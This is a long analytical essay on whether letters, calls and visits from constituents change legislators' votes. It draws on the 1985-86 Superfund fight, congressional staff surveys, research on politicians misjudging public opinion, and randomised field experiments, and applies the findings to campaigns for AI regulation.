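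The House vote in 1984 was 323 to 33, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 831* (1984), though some retellings wrongly give it as 323 to 53. Either count overstates support for the bill. Jack Clough, who worked for Energy and Commerce Committee chair John Dingell, recalls in EPA's oral history interview *Jack Clough* (2006) that members voted for the bill "with the understanding that the bill would never be signed into law". Democratic leaders thought it might help Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. Even a recorded floor vote can therefore reflect as little commitment as cosponsorship, and some of the support that seemed to disappear in 1985 was probably never there.

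Clough's account of the subcommittee's revolt is mostly about moderate members and industry. James Florio, the subcommittee's chairman, had made the 1984 bill even tougher, and moderates asked Dingell to help them write an alternative. A lobbyist for an industry association went from office to office assuring staff that Florio didn't have the votes and that they could safely hold out. In July the full committee approved a bill that raised spending to $2 billion a year but omitted many of the deadlines and cleanup standards that environmentalists wanted. Henry Waxman, a Democrat on the committee, called it "one of the best sweetheart deals ever produced" for the oil and chemical industries (Los Angeles Times, *House Environmentalists Vow to Block Superfund Bill*, 1985).

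The House bill did become stronger over the next five months, but the letters were not the only pressure on Congress:

- In October another House committee, Public Works and Transportation, approved a $10.1 billion plan with stronger environmental standards than the alternatives, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported. Any final bill had to reconcile the two committees' versions.
- The programme's taxing authority expired on 30 September, and the Environmental Protection Agency had threatened to stop or delay work at 114 sites.
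- In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Leonhart (1986), in *Congress in 1985*, attributes the Senate bill's rules on telling the public about local chemicals to that disaster.
- Waxman and Florio were willing to let the issue run into the 1986 elections, when members would find it harder to vote for a weak bill.

In late July, at the start of the five months of pressure, several congressional lobbyists told the Los Angeles Times that they expected a compromise environmentalists could accept. They may have been anticipating the letters, but they also knew about most of the other pressures.

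Letters are more likely to have changed the outcome on two close amendments than on the final vote in December, when the bill would have passed even if a hundred of its supporters had voted against it. One amendment made companies report their emissions of cancer-causing and other extremely hazardous chemicals to the public, and it passed by 212 to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund*. The other, which passed by 220 to 206, put most of the cost on oil and chemical companies instead of spreading it over manufacturers generally, as the Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported. If letters won over even one supporter of the reporting amendment, it would have failed without them, but the same is true of anything else that won over one member.

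A better test would compare members from the districts where the Sierra Club was active with the rest, before and after the campaign. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the club chose key districts. If it picked members who looked persuadable, those members might have moved further than their colleagues even if nobody had sent letters.

The final law also differed from the House bill. Negotiations with the Senate lasted until the following autumn, and Clough's job included getting enough proxies for Dingell's side to control the House delegation. The House bill would have required the agency to start work at 600 sites within five years; the compromise required 375, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$8.5-Billion Superfund Plan OKd*. The compromise kept the reporting requirement. The Senate approved it by 88 to 8 and the House by 386 to 27. President Reagan had wanted a much smaller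 programme, but the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Signs $9-Billion Toxic Waste Measure* reports that Congress would almost certainly have overridden a veto, and he signed the bill in October 1986.

Public pressure probably made it harder for members to let the programme lapse, and Clough says most of them found failing to renew it politically unacceptable. The evidence that letters made the law stronger is much weaker.

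Support from nearly everyone may not be enough to pass a bill either. In 1994 the next Superfund renewal had backing from Chrysler, Monsanto and the Sierra Club. It passed the Energy and Commerce Committee by 44 to 0, so more letters to the committee could not have won it more votes there. Democratic leaders still withdrew it in the last days of the session because of disputes over labourers' wages, threatened amendments from conservative Republicans and a shortage of time (Steinzor, 1995, *The Reauthorization of Superfund*).

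### Evidence from many issues

Researchers usually test whether public opinion affects policy by comparing many legislators or many issues. In *Constituency Opinion*, Bartels (1991) compared House members' positions on defence spending at the start of Reagan's presidency with opinion in their districts, and found that members from districts that wanted more spending were more likely to support it. National events can't explain these differences, because all the members lived through the same ones. But voters tend to elect people who agree with them, so some of the match would exist even without pressure from constituents.

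In 2003, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed studies of opinion and policy from major journals. In about three-quarters of the cases, public opinion had a statistically significant effect on policy. The effect was larger on salient issues, and it remained strong when researchers accounted for interest groups and elites. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, who are trying to make their issue more salient. However, a statistically significant effect may be small, and researchers can study only issues covered by polls, which tend to be prominent. Opinion probably has less influence on the technical details of an AI bill. The studies measured opinion with polls, so they can't show whether letters add anything.

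A 2021 systematic review by Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard is less encouraging. It covered research on economic inequality and political responsiveness, much of it on whether governments listen to rich people more than to everyone else. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that assesses the case for messaging campaigns, reports that the studies disagreed sharply. Some found that public opinion mattered a great deal, while others found that it mattered far less than the views of elites or interest groups. The results depended on the researchers' approach and statistical model. One difficulty is that rich and poor people agree on many policies, and when they do, researchers can't tell whose opinion the government followed.

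For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and interviewed people on the different sides. Neither spending on lobbying nor donations from political action committees, which raise money for candidates, predicted who won. But the researchers doubted that money was useless, because comparing individual groups can hide its effect. Opposing groups may cancel each other out, and rich groups often have allies with little money. A campaign with less money than the AI companies is therefore not bound to lose, but the result is not evidence that letters can make up the difference.

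They also found that the most common outcome was no change in policy. People who write to ask Congress to require testing of AI systems have to overcome that inertia. The same inertia helps people who write to oppose preemption, a federal law or rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, because they win if Congress does nothing.

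## What legislators and their staff say in surveys

Whether letters can overcome that inertia depends partly on how congressional offices regard them. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises these offices and trains citizens to lobby them, has surveyed staff on this three times. Each time, it asked how much influence various kinds of contact with the Washington office might have on their member if the member had not reached a firm decision on an issue. The table gives the share who answered "some" or "a lot".

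| Kind of contact | 2004–05 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from constituents | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Personal letters by post | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| Personal emails | 94% | 88% | 92% |
| Form emails | 63% | 51% | 56% |

The earliest figures come from *Communicating with Congress* (Fitch and Goldschmidt, 2005), which combined four online surveys, and 335 people answered the questions about influence. The 2010 figures come from *Communicating with Congress* (Congressional Management Foundation, 2011) and are based on 194 senior managers and mail staff out of 260 respondents. The 2015 figures come from *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017). About 190 of the survey's 233 respondents answered these questions.

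These samples are large for Congress, where staff are busy and wary of researchers, but they are not random. Fitch and Goldschmidt say that none of their research produced representative data. Just under a quarter of House chiefs of staff replied to them, and those who did may care more about constituent mail than those who didn't. The mix of jobs also changed between surveys. Staff who handle the mail made up much of the sample in the first two, while the 2015 survey went to chiefs of staff, legislative and communications directors, and legislative assistants. The fall from 99% to 94% for visits may therefore not reflect any change in staff's views.

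The share of staff who thought a personal letter by post would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member roughly halved in six years, while the combined share for "some" and "a lot" fell by only six percentage points. In the first survey, 44% chose "a lot" for personal letters and 34% for personal emails. In 2010 the figures were 20% and 19%. The samples differed, and the 2010 answer read "a lot of positive influence", which may have put some people off choosing it.

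Staff ratings of visits held up much better. In 2010, 46% of staff thought visits would have a lot of influence. *How to Hug a Porcupine*, a set of Congressional Management Foundation training slides whose totals match the 2015 survey, gives 54%. These answers support PauseAI's promise about meetings more than they would support the same promise about emails. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the visit itself. People who travel to an office tend to be better prepared and more committed than people who send an email, and staff may be responding to that.

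In 2015, 91% of staff surveyed said it was helpful for a message to explain a bill's effect on the district or state, but only 9% said messages frequently did so. Reasons for supporting or opposing the bill were helpful to 90%, and half saw them frequently. A nurse or teacher writing about AI at work could describe a local effect, but someone writing about extinction risk can't easily do so, since the effect would be the same everywhere.

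Staff in Fitch and Goldschmidt's focus groups found letters most useful early on, when the office was still researching an issue and working out its position. This is another reason to expect early letters to count for more than later ones.

There is less evidence on state legislatures, which have made much of the law on AI. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*, a summary for animal advocates of a study of state legislative offices, reports a similar preference for personal messages from constituents. Democratic and Republican offices did not differ noticeably. Rural legislators were more interested in phone calls and visits than urban ones, and gave individual messages more weight. This sample may not have been representative of the country either.

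### Are fifty messages enough?

Campaigners often cite a more striking result, that fewer than fifty personal messages are enough for about 70% of congressional offices. Some campaigners take "enough" to mean that an undecided member will do what the writers ask. That would be remarkable, since fifty people are less than 0.01% of a House district.

Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, a page for the climate group's volunteers, reports that 70% of congressional staff said it takes fewer than fifty personalised emails to get their office's attention, and 16% said fewer than fifty form emails would cause their office to consider taking the action requested. Both figures are about emails, not letters or calls, and neither measures whether an office took the action.

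Citizens' Climate Lobby attributes both figures to a foundation report called *Communicating with Congress*, but that is the title of a series. The two reports that give the 2010 and 2015 influence results do not contain the question. Because Citizens' Climate Lobby paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, the two halves of its sentence may describe one question or two. If it was one question, about considering the requested action, the 70% figure is stronger than it looks in the paraphrase. Even then, an office that considers a request may well refuse it.

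The foundation's slides include the wording of a similar question about social media, which asked staff how many similar comments on a post were enough for the office "to pay attention to". Thirty-five per cent chose fewer than ten, 45% chose ten to thirty, and 21% chose more than thirty. These answers are about attention, so they don't show that thirty Facebook comments can change a vote in Congress. The same caution applies to fifty emails.

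Fifty personal emails would probably get an office's attention, which is still worth having. If they all arrived in one week, they would equal between 15% and 50% of the usual personal mail in an office that receives 1,000 messages. Spread over a year, they would average about one a week, which is easy to miss. Campaigners repeat the claim without a time limit, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

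### What staff have reason to say

For nine of the ten kinds of contact in the foundation's published 2015 results, more than 80% of staff thought the contact would have at least some influence on an undecided member. The figure was 87% for a local newspaper editorial and 83% for a visit from a lobbyist. These answers mostly show that staff don't like to call any kind of contact useless. The share who chose "a lot" is more informative. It was 54% for visits from constituents and only 7% for visits from lobbyists.

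That result makes Congress look good, which is a reason to doubt it. Staff work for someone whose job is to represent constituents, and few would want to tell a researcher that lobbyists have more influence, even in an anonymous survey. *Writing Your Representatives* makes this objection and adds that lobbyists told its author that policymakers pay more attention to them than to constituents. Lobbyists, however, have an interest in saying so. Policymakers may also tell constituents and lobbyists what each wants to hear, in which case both groups could be honestly reporting what they were told.

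The foundation also has an interest in the answer. Between 2015 and 2017 it taught more than 16,000 people how to communicate with Congress, and some of the trade associations and companies that paid for its research organise such communication. Because it trains advocates, it is unlikely to look for evidence that advocacy fails. This doesn't mean that it distorted the results, and it has published some that are awkward for advocacy groups, such as staff's low opinion of form emails.

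Comparing staff answers to one of the survey's questions with how members vote helps check how well staff describe what drives decisions. The foundation asked staff what was very important when they advised their member on a vote or on cosponsoring a bill. According to the slides, 81% chose the position of a key group with constituents in the district, 49% the position of the committee's chair or senior minority member, and only 21% the position of party leaders. Yet when the two parties oppose each other on a vote in Congress, members side with their own party around nine times in ten.

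One innocent explanation is that members of the same party agree about many things before any leader speaks, and leaders often decide which bills come to a vote, so staff may rarely have to weigh leaders' wishes openly. Another is that staff could be thinking of the many small decisions on which leaders have no view, such as whether to cosponsor a bill on Alzheimer's research. Fitch and colleagues stress that the great majority of decisions are of this kind, and concede that on the few high-profile ones "many other factors are involved". A bill to license the most powerful AI systems, opposed by some of the largest companies in the country, would be one of the high-profile ones.

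The word "undecided" in the main question matters for the same reason. If 50 of the 435 House members are undecided on an AI bill, the answers are evidence only about letters to those 50. They also don't show how many members are undecided. On AI that number has probably been high by the standards of Congress, because neither party had a settled position when the campaigns began. It falls whenever party leaders or the president take a side, which is also when campaigners most want people to write.

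Staff were also predicting what might happen, and it is easier to be generous about that than about what did happen. When LegBranch asked a smaller group of staff how their offices used constituent contact in practice, their answers were much less encouraging. Both sets of answers can be true, because a letter could influence an undecided member who reads it even if few letters are read by undecided members.

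The foundation came closer to a test when it gave 44 people from food banks about 40 hours of training each and surveyed the congressional staff they then met. Of those staff, 97% thought the trained advocates were very prepared, while 12% said the same of constituents in general. About 95% considered the advocates a trustworthy source on issues affecting the people they served. The comparison isn't quite fair, because even without training, people who run food banks would probably have impressed staff more than the average visitor. The foundation also didn't measure what members did afterwards.

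### How well legislators know their constituents

In 2010 the foundation asked 138 senior congressional managers and communications staff what was important for understanding constituents' views. Seventy per cent said personal messages were very important, compared with 13% for paper surveys and polls and 7% for online ones. Congressional offices therefore learn about their districts mainly from the people who contact them, which is cheap and quick but exposes them to participation bias.

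Researchers have tested how well politicians know their constituents' opinions by asking them to guess those opinions and comparing the guesses with polls. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes did this first, in *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), with interviews from 116 House districts after the 1958 election. They calculated the correlation between opinion in each district and the member's perception of it, where 1 would mean that perceptions rose exactly in line with opinion and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.19 for foreign affairs, 0.17 for social welfare and 0.63 for civil rights. Squaring these figures shows that differences in opinion between districts could account for about 4%, 3% and 40% of the variation in members' perceptions.

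Members may have known more than this suggests. Miller and Stokes interviewed fewer than twenty voters in the average district, so they measured opinion poorly, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The problem was smaller for civil rights, because opinion differed so much between the South and the rest of the country that even a tiny sample would show the difference. But constituents also cared most about civil rights, and a member who misjudged their views could expect to hear from them.

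A correlation also misses errors that all members share. If every member overestimated support for a policy by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron looked for such errors in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). In 2012 and 2014 they surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates on nine issues and compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each district.

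Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans by much more than Democrats. In an early version of the paper, based on the 2012 survey, conservative politicians were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average and liberal politicians by several points. An error of 20 points could easily change a vote, because a conservative legislator in a district where 58% of people supported a policy would typically have believed that most of them opposed it. Republicans and Democrats also gave different estimates for the same district, so differences between the districts they represent don't explain the gap.

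Senior congressional staff, who advise members on how to vote, also misjudge constituents' opinions. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked 101 of them to estimate constituents' opinions on five issues, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide emissions. The staff were systematically wrong, again mostly by overestimating how conservative constituents were. The sample is small, so the figures for any one issue or party are rough.

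Politicians outside America also misjudge public opinion. *Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), by Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues, compared politicians' estimates of public opinion with polls in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. The politicians made large errors, regularly mistook which side had the majority, and were hardly better at guessing than ordinary citizens. They also misjudged their own party's voters. A companion study of 866 politicians in the same four countries, led by Jean-Benoit Pilet, found that most thought the public was more right-wing than it was.

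These results are somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners. If legislators have a poor idea of what constituents want even on old issues, they are unlikely to have a better one on a new issue like AI.

### When contact causes the mistake

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians misjudged their districts because of who contacted them. In the years around their surveys, Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators, Republican ones above all. A legislator who assumed these people were representative of the district would have thought it more conservative than it was.

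The imbalance would not have to be large to mislead a legislator. Suppose 60% of a district supports a policy and 40% opposes it, but opponents are 2.25 times as likely to write. For every 60 letters in favour there will be 90 against, so only 40% of the mail will support the policy. A legislator who judged opinion in her district by her mail would underestimate support by 20 percentage points and conclude that most of her constituents opposed the policy.

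This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Broockman and Skovron showed that contact and misperception leaned in the same direction. They did not show that more lopsided mail caused legislators to make bigger mistakes. In more recent data from Neblo's survey and Page and Ruebeck's experiments, people on the right were no more willing than others to write to legislators. If mail misleads legislators, their errors should by now have shrunk or even changed direction on issues where liberals write more. If legislators still overestimate voters' conservatism by as much as before, something else is probably responsible. The results from Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also count somewhat against a purely American explanation, unless right-wing voters dominate politicians' contacts in those countries too.

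Hertel-Fernandez and his colleagues found two other likely causes. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more skewed perceptions of constituents' views, although they may have chosen those groups because they already saw the district that way. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. An aide who uses AI all day and likes it may assume that voters like it too, while one who has read a lot about extinction risk may overestimate how much it worries people.

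They also ran an experiment in which they described to staff a batch of letters about a bill and varied who had sent them. Staff were more likely to think the letters represented constituents' opinions if the writers were described as employees of a large company in the district than if they were described simply as constituents. Employees of one company are a less representative sample of the district, so staff were not judging the letters only by how well the writers represented it. They may have been thinking about local jobs. This is bad news for AI campaigners in any district where a large technology company employs many people and can ask them to write.

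If contact does mislead legislators about what their constituents want, then letters must have some influence on what legislators believe, which supports part of the campaigners' case. But it also means that the letters were poor evidence of constituents' views and that legislators did not correct for this. Campaigners who cite these studies to show that letters work must also admit that letters may work by misleading legislators.

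Letters from an unrepresentative group can make a legislator's estimate of district opinion more or less accurate, depending on where she starts. Suppose 70% of a district wants AI companies to have their systems tested by outsiders, and the member thinks the figure is 45%. Letters from worried constituents might raise her estimate to 65%, which is much closer. If the letters keep coming and her estimate reaches 85%, it is 15 percentage points too high. She can't tell from the letters when to stop raising her estimate, but she could from a poll of the district. Political scientists have tried sending such polls to state legislators.

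### Officials and the public on AI

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 US adults, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, to developing it as quickly as possible. This included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

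Polls on more extreme dangers are harder to interpret, because most people have not thought much about the questions before a pollster asks, and someone who ticks "somewhat concerned" about extinction may rarely worry about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. In YouGov's polls that year, about four in ten Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race.

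British opinion looks similar. In a survey of about 3,500 people published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. All these polls predate much of the news about AI in 2026, so concern may well be higher now.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most of them supported government oversight of AI. Democrats were more consistently in favour, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI, and they worried most about surveillance, misinformation and political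 polarisation.

Local officials and the public both seem to want regulation, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the officials answered different questions, two or three years before the polls. An official who favours strict rules on facial recognition, for instance, would count as a supporter of regulation but might have no interest in superintelligence. County commissioners and town councillors also don't write the laws that AI campaigners want.

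More importantly, the survey measured officials' own views, not the perception gap, which is the difference between what constituents think and what officials believe they think. A legislator could favour strict rules on AI but wrongly suppose that her voters don't, and might keep quiet until they wrote to her. Another could oppose strict rules while knowing that most of her voters want them. Only the first would learn something new from letters about voters' opinions, and a survey of legislators' own views can't show which legislators misjudge their voters.

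The American studies of the perception gap didn't cover AI either, so the size of the gap on AI has to be guessed from other issues. It may be smaller, because large majorities in both parties favour some regulation of AI, and a member who assumed that most people in her district did too would be right in nearly every case. But support for background checks on gun buyers is also overwhelming and bipartisan, and politicians underestimated it badly. The gap could be larger for the specific measures campaigners demand, such as a pause in development or an international treaty, because legislators have fewer polls on these and may assume that only enthusiasts support them.

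Researchers could measure the gap directly, and fairly easily, by asking legislators or their senior staff what percentage of constituents want, say, compulsory outside testing of the most powerful AI systems, and asking voters in those districts whether they want it. They could also ask how many letters about AI each office had received. Districts where people are more worried would also send more letters, so researchers could compare offices whose voters had given similar answers. If the offices with more letters still gave higher estimates, that would suggest that letters shape what members believe. It would also help to ask members how many constituents they think would change their vote over AI, because a member who correctly guesses that 80% want regulation may still believe that almost none of them would vote against her for doing nothing.

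## Field experiments on messages to legislators

Legislators' votes are better evidence of whether letters work than their staff's answers to a survey. But comparing legislators who received many letters with those who received few can be badly misleading, because campaigners don't choose their targets at random. Suppose a campaign sends most of its letters to 40 of 100 legislators because they seem open to its bill. If 30 of those 40 vote for it and 20 of the other 60 do, support is 75% in the first group and 33% in the second, but the gap could be just as wide even if the letters had no effect.

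Campaigns can also make letters look useless by targeting legislators who don't yet support them. In 2019 People's Vote, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, emailed supporters whose MPs had not backed one and urged them to write to those MPs (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*). Comparing those MPs with the rest would show more letters going to the MPs who were less supportive of a referendum.

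A legislator's votes can match her mail even without a campaign, because voters tend to elect people who agree with them. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten American states with opinion in the legislators' districts. Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time, but their own ideology explained their votes better than constituents' opinions did.

A randomised experiment avoids these problems. Researchers randomly choose which legislators a campaign will target and use the rest as a control group. Persuadable legislators are no more likely to be chosen than others, so any difference between the groups' votes must come from the campaign or from chance. Differences due to chance can be large because legislatures have few members.

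### Three emails in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, ran a field experiment for *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). He explains in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws?* that he worked with the American Cancer Society on its campaign for a bill to make workplaces smoke-free. Real constituents wrote about a real bill, but the legislators they contacted were chosen at random. Porter Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review for campaigners, reports that the experiment covered 120 state legislators and that email software directed supporters' messages to those in the treatment group.

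Each targeted legislator received about three emails. In *Seeking Policy Impact?* (2023), Bergan puts the effect at 20 percentage points on critical votes.

That is a surprisingly large effect for three emails, and the true effect is probably smaller. If the two groups were equal in size and about half the legislators supported the bill, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so an estimate of 20 points would be consistent with a true effect of 2 to 38. Adjusting for party and past votes would narrow the range somewhat. In a study this small, only a large estimate is statistically significant. If emails really raised support by 10 points, only about one such study in five would find a significant effect. Those studies' estimates would average 23 points, and people are more likely to hear about them.

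The setting also helped, because New Hampshire's legislators open their own email and represent few people. Three messages from constituents may be more than they usually get on a bill. *Writing Your Representatives* suggests the messages were probably form letters, though Bergan's paper doesn't specify. If so, even form letters can change votes when legislators receive few messages about a bill.

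### Calls in Michigan

Bergan thought phone calls might work better than emails, and in 2011 he and his colleague Richard Cole tested calls in Michigan. A coalition there was campaigning for a bill that would require the state's public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. The bill was named after Matt Epling, a teenager who had killed himself after severe bullying.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the state's 148 legislators a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. They balanced the groups by party, chamber, past votes on bullying and other factors. A consulting firm then phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. It spread the calls over two weeks, and the researchers recorded how each legislator voted on the final bill.

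Bergan reports that legislators in the groups assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the study included so few legislators that the true effect could easily be half as large.

The districts were chosen at random, so people in a district that produced 65 calls did not, on average, support the bill any more strongly than people in a district that produced none. A legislator who took the calls as a sign of unusually strong local feeling would have been wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that calls change votes, but not that legislators draw sound conclusions from them.

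If calls worked by making legislators afraid of losing votes, they should have had more effect in competitive districts. Bergan detected no difference in effect between safe and competitive seats, or between the parties. This is only weak evidence against the electoral explanation, because detecting a difference between two effects takes many more legislators than detecting the effect itself. Matsusaka's much larger dataset is stronger evidence against that explanation, since it shows no reliable link between competitive elections and voting with the district.

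### Why more calls made no difference

Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those assigned 22. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators seldom hear from constituents except on a few prominent issues, so a handful of calls may be enough to influence a vote.

This only partly fits the letters-as-signals inference. A legislator who assumed that a fixed share of concerned constituents call would infer about three times as many concerned constituents from 65 calls as from 22. She might still vote the same way in both cases if 22 calls were enough to convince her that supporting the bill was safe. She might also suspect an organised campaign, in which case she would learn little from further messages, as in the likelihood calculation for twelve letters.

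The same pattern could arise if the calls only drew attention to the bill, because the first few would have most of the effect. A legislator with no opinion might look the bill up, find that it would have schools adopt a policy against bullying, and decide to vote for it. Calls that work this way help only bills that legislators favor once they look into them.

It is also possible that more calls helped but the study was too small to detect it. Suppose each of the four groups had 37 legislators and about 80% of them voted for the bill. If 65 calls raised support by 10 points more than 22 calls did, a simple comparison would fail to detect the difference about four times in five. The 65-call group showed a slightly weaker effect than the others, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

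The researchers could have distinguished between the first two explanations by asking legislators after the vote what share of their constituents supported the bill. If the calls worked as a signal, legislators who received them would give higher estimates than those who didn't. If the calls only drew attention, the estimates would be similar, but the legislators who received calls would know more about the bill. Neither the New Hampshire nor the Michigan experiment measured beliefs, so campaigners who cite them to support the inference are citing evidence about votes. The Michigan experiment also had no group that received one, three or ten calls, so it can't show how few are enough.

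### Giving legislators a poll

An experiment in New Mexico came closer to testing whether legislators change their votes when they learn what constituents want. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008. They gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

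This is the best experimental support for one part of the campaigners' case, that legislators want to follow their districts but don't know what their districts want. It is less useful as evidence about letters, because campaigners collect letters only from their own side, while a poll includes people who would never write. A poll can also show that the district disagrees with the campaign, and a legislator who learned that her constituents opposed a proposal would have been more likely to vote against it.

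Legislators also talk to one another, which complicates all of these experiments. If a legislator who sees a poll tells a colleague in the control group about it, both may change their votes, and the comparison will understate the poll's effect. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data in 2014 and estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large once he allowed for this spread of information. He later found a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. In his correction, *Information Spillovers* (2016), he concluded that there was not enough evidence that the information had influenced legislators who hadn't received it directly.

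*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) describes a later, much less successful attempt to inform legislators. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use a website showing constituents' opinions on several issues. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what constituents thought.

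The two results may be compatible, because the New Mexico legislators received a few figures on spending they were about to vote on, while those in Kalla and Porter's study had to visit a website that wasn't tied to a particular vote. It is harder to explain why legislators who looked at the data still misjudged their constituents, but they may have forgotten the figures or not believed them. If they didn't believe a large survey, they have even less reason to believe twelve letters. An AI campaign that can afford a poll of one district should probably deliver the result shortly before a vote, in a form that takes a minute to read.

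### Lobbyists, donors and ordinary constituents

Experiments with lobbyists test whether legislators respond to expertise. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and measured whether legislators publicly supported bills or budget items. The estimates below are in percentage points, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

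| Date | Legislators | What the lobbyist added | Measure of support | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 81 | Face-to-face briefing | Cosponsorship | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| 2016 | 210 | Research sheet by email | Tweets | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| 2017 | 206 | Research sheet by email and post | Tweets | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| 2018 | 196 | Email with economic forecasts | Tweets | 0.0 | Not calculable |

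Some of these null results are less informative than they look. In the two experiments with research sheets, the lobbyist also emailed the control group to ask for a tweet, so the comparison measures only the effect of the sheet. In the 2018 experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, which suggests that legislators rarely tweet at a lobbyist's request, whatever they think of the policy.

The face-to-face experiment is the most relevant to AI campaigners. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who supported 16 bills for veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four of the bills. An effect as large as the one in Michigan is far outside the range in the table. But he offered facts about policy, while the Michigan callers offered evidence that constituents cared, so both results could be right. AI researchers who brief legislators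 on technical risks are more like the veteran than the callers.

A member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings to other legislators, whose rate of cosponsorship was 27%, compared with 16% in the control group. Part of the gap arose because the lottery had given the staffer more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the estimate to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. An earlier experiment with the same staffer supports this conclusion, but the difference in this one could be due to chance.

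They also describe an unpublished experiment by Alan Yan that compared calls from constituents with calls from an interest group's staff. The staff's calls did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. This is consistent with legislators responding to signs of local concern.

Large effects are also hard to believe because of what Camp and colleagues call the piranha problem. Parties, reporters, lobbyists and constituents all try to influence the same vote, and they can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on it. If three emails usually moved votes by 20 points, legislators would often change sides when somebody organised a few friends. Either the effect is usually much smaller, or it is large only on bills that nobody else is pressing legislators about.

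No randomised study has measured the effect of constituents' messages on votes in Congress, but one tested whether mentioning donations helps constituents get meetings there. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. All the attendees were campaign donors, but the emails randomly described them either as donors or simply as constituents. According to Porter Magee, senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when the email mentioned donations.

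Earlier laboratory experiments suggested the opposite. When Michelle Chin and her colleagues asked 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff to fill in an imaginary diary, they favored requests from constituents but not those from political action committees. The experiments differed in several ways, but staff may well have been more generous to constituents in the exercise than they are in practice. Surveys of how much letters matter call for caution for the same reason. Someone who follows PauseAI's advice and asks for a meeting will probably see a junior staff member unless she has given money.

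Whether legislators reply at all can depend on who appears to be writing. In a 2011 study, Daniel Butler and Broockman emailed 4,859 state legislators asking for help registering to vote. The legislators replied to 60.5% of emails signed Jake Mueller and 55.3% of otherwise similar ones signed DeShawn Jackson. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner also measured replies, which are much easier to measure than influence, when they tested letters written by AI.

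### What makes a message more persuasive

Legislators may discount a letter because they disagree with it. Bergan describes two surveys in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local policymakers to rate the writer of an invented letter about a controversial policy. Policymakers thought the writer knew less about the subject if the letter opposed their view.

Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan tried to reduce officials' tendency to view constituents less favourably when they disagree with them. They showed elected local officials an email for or against raising the minimum wage. Some versions gave only an opinion, some added that the writer had read a lot about the subject, and some summarised and cited a study. Officials who disagreed with the writer gave lower ratings on all five measures, including the writer's sincerity and how well the writer represented the community.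 Citing a study made them more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and this had a larger effect than claiming to have read about the subject.

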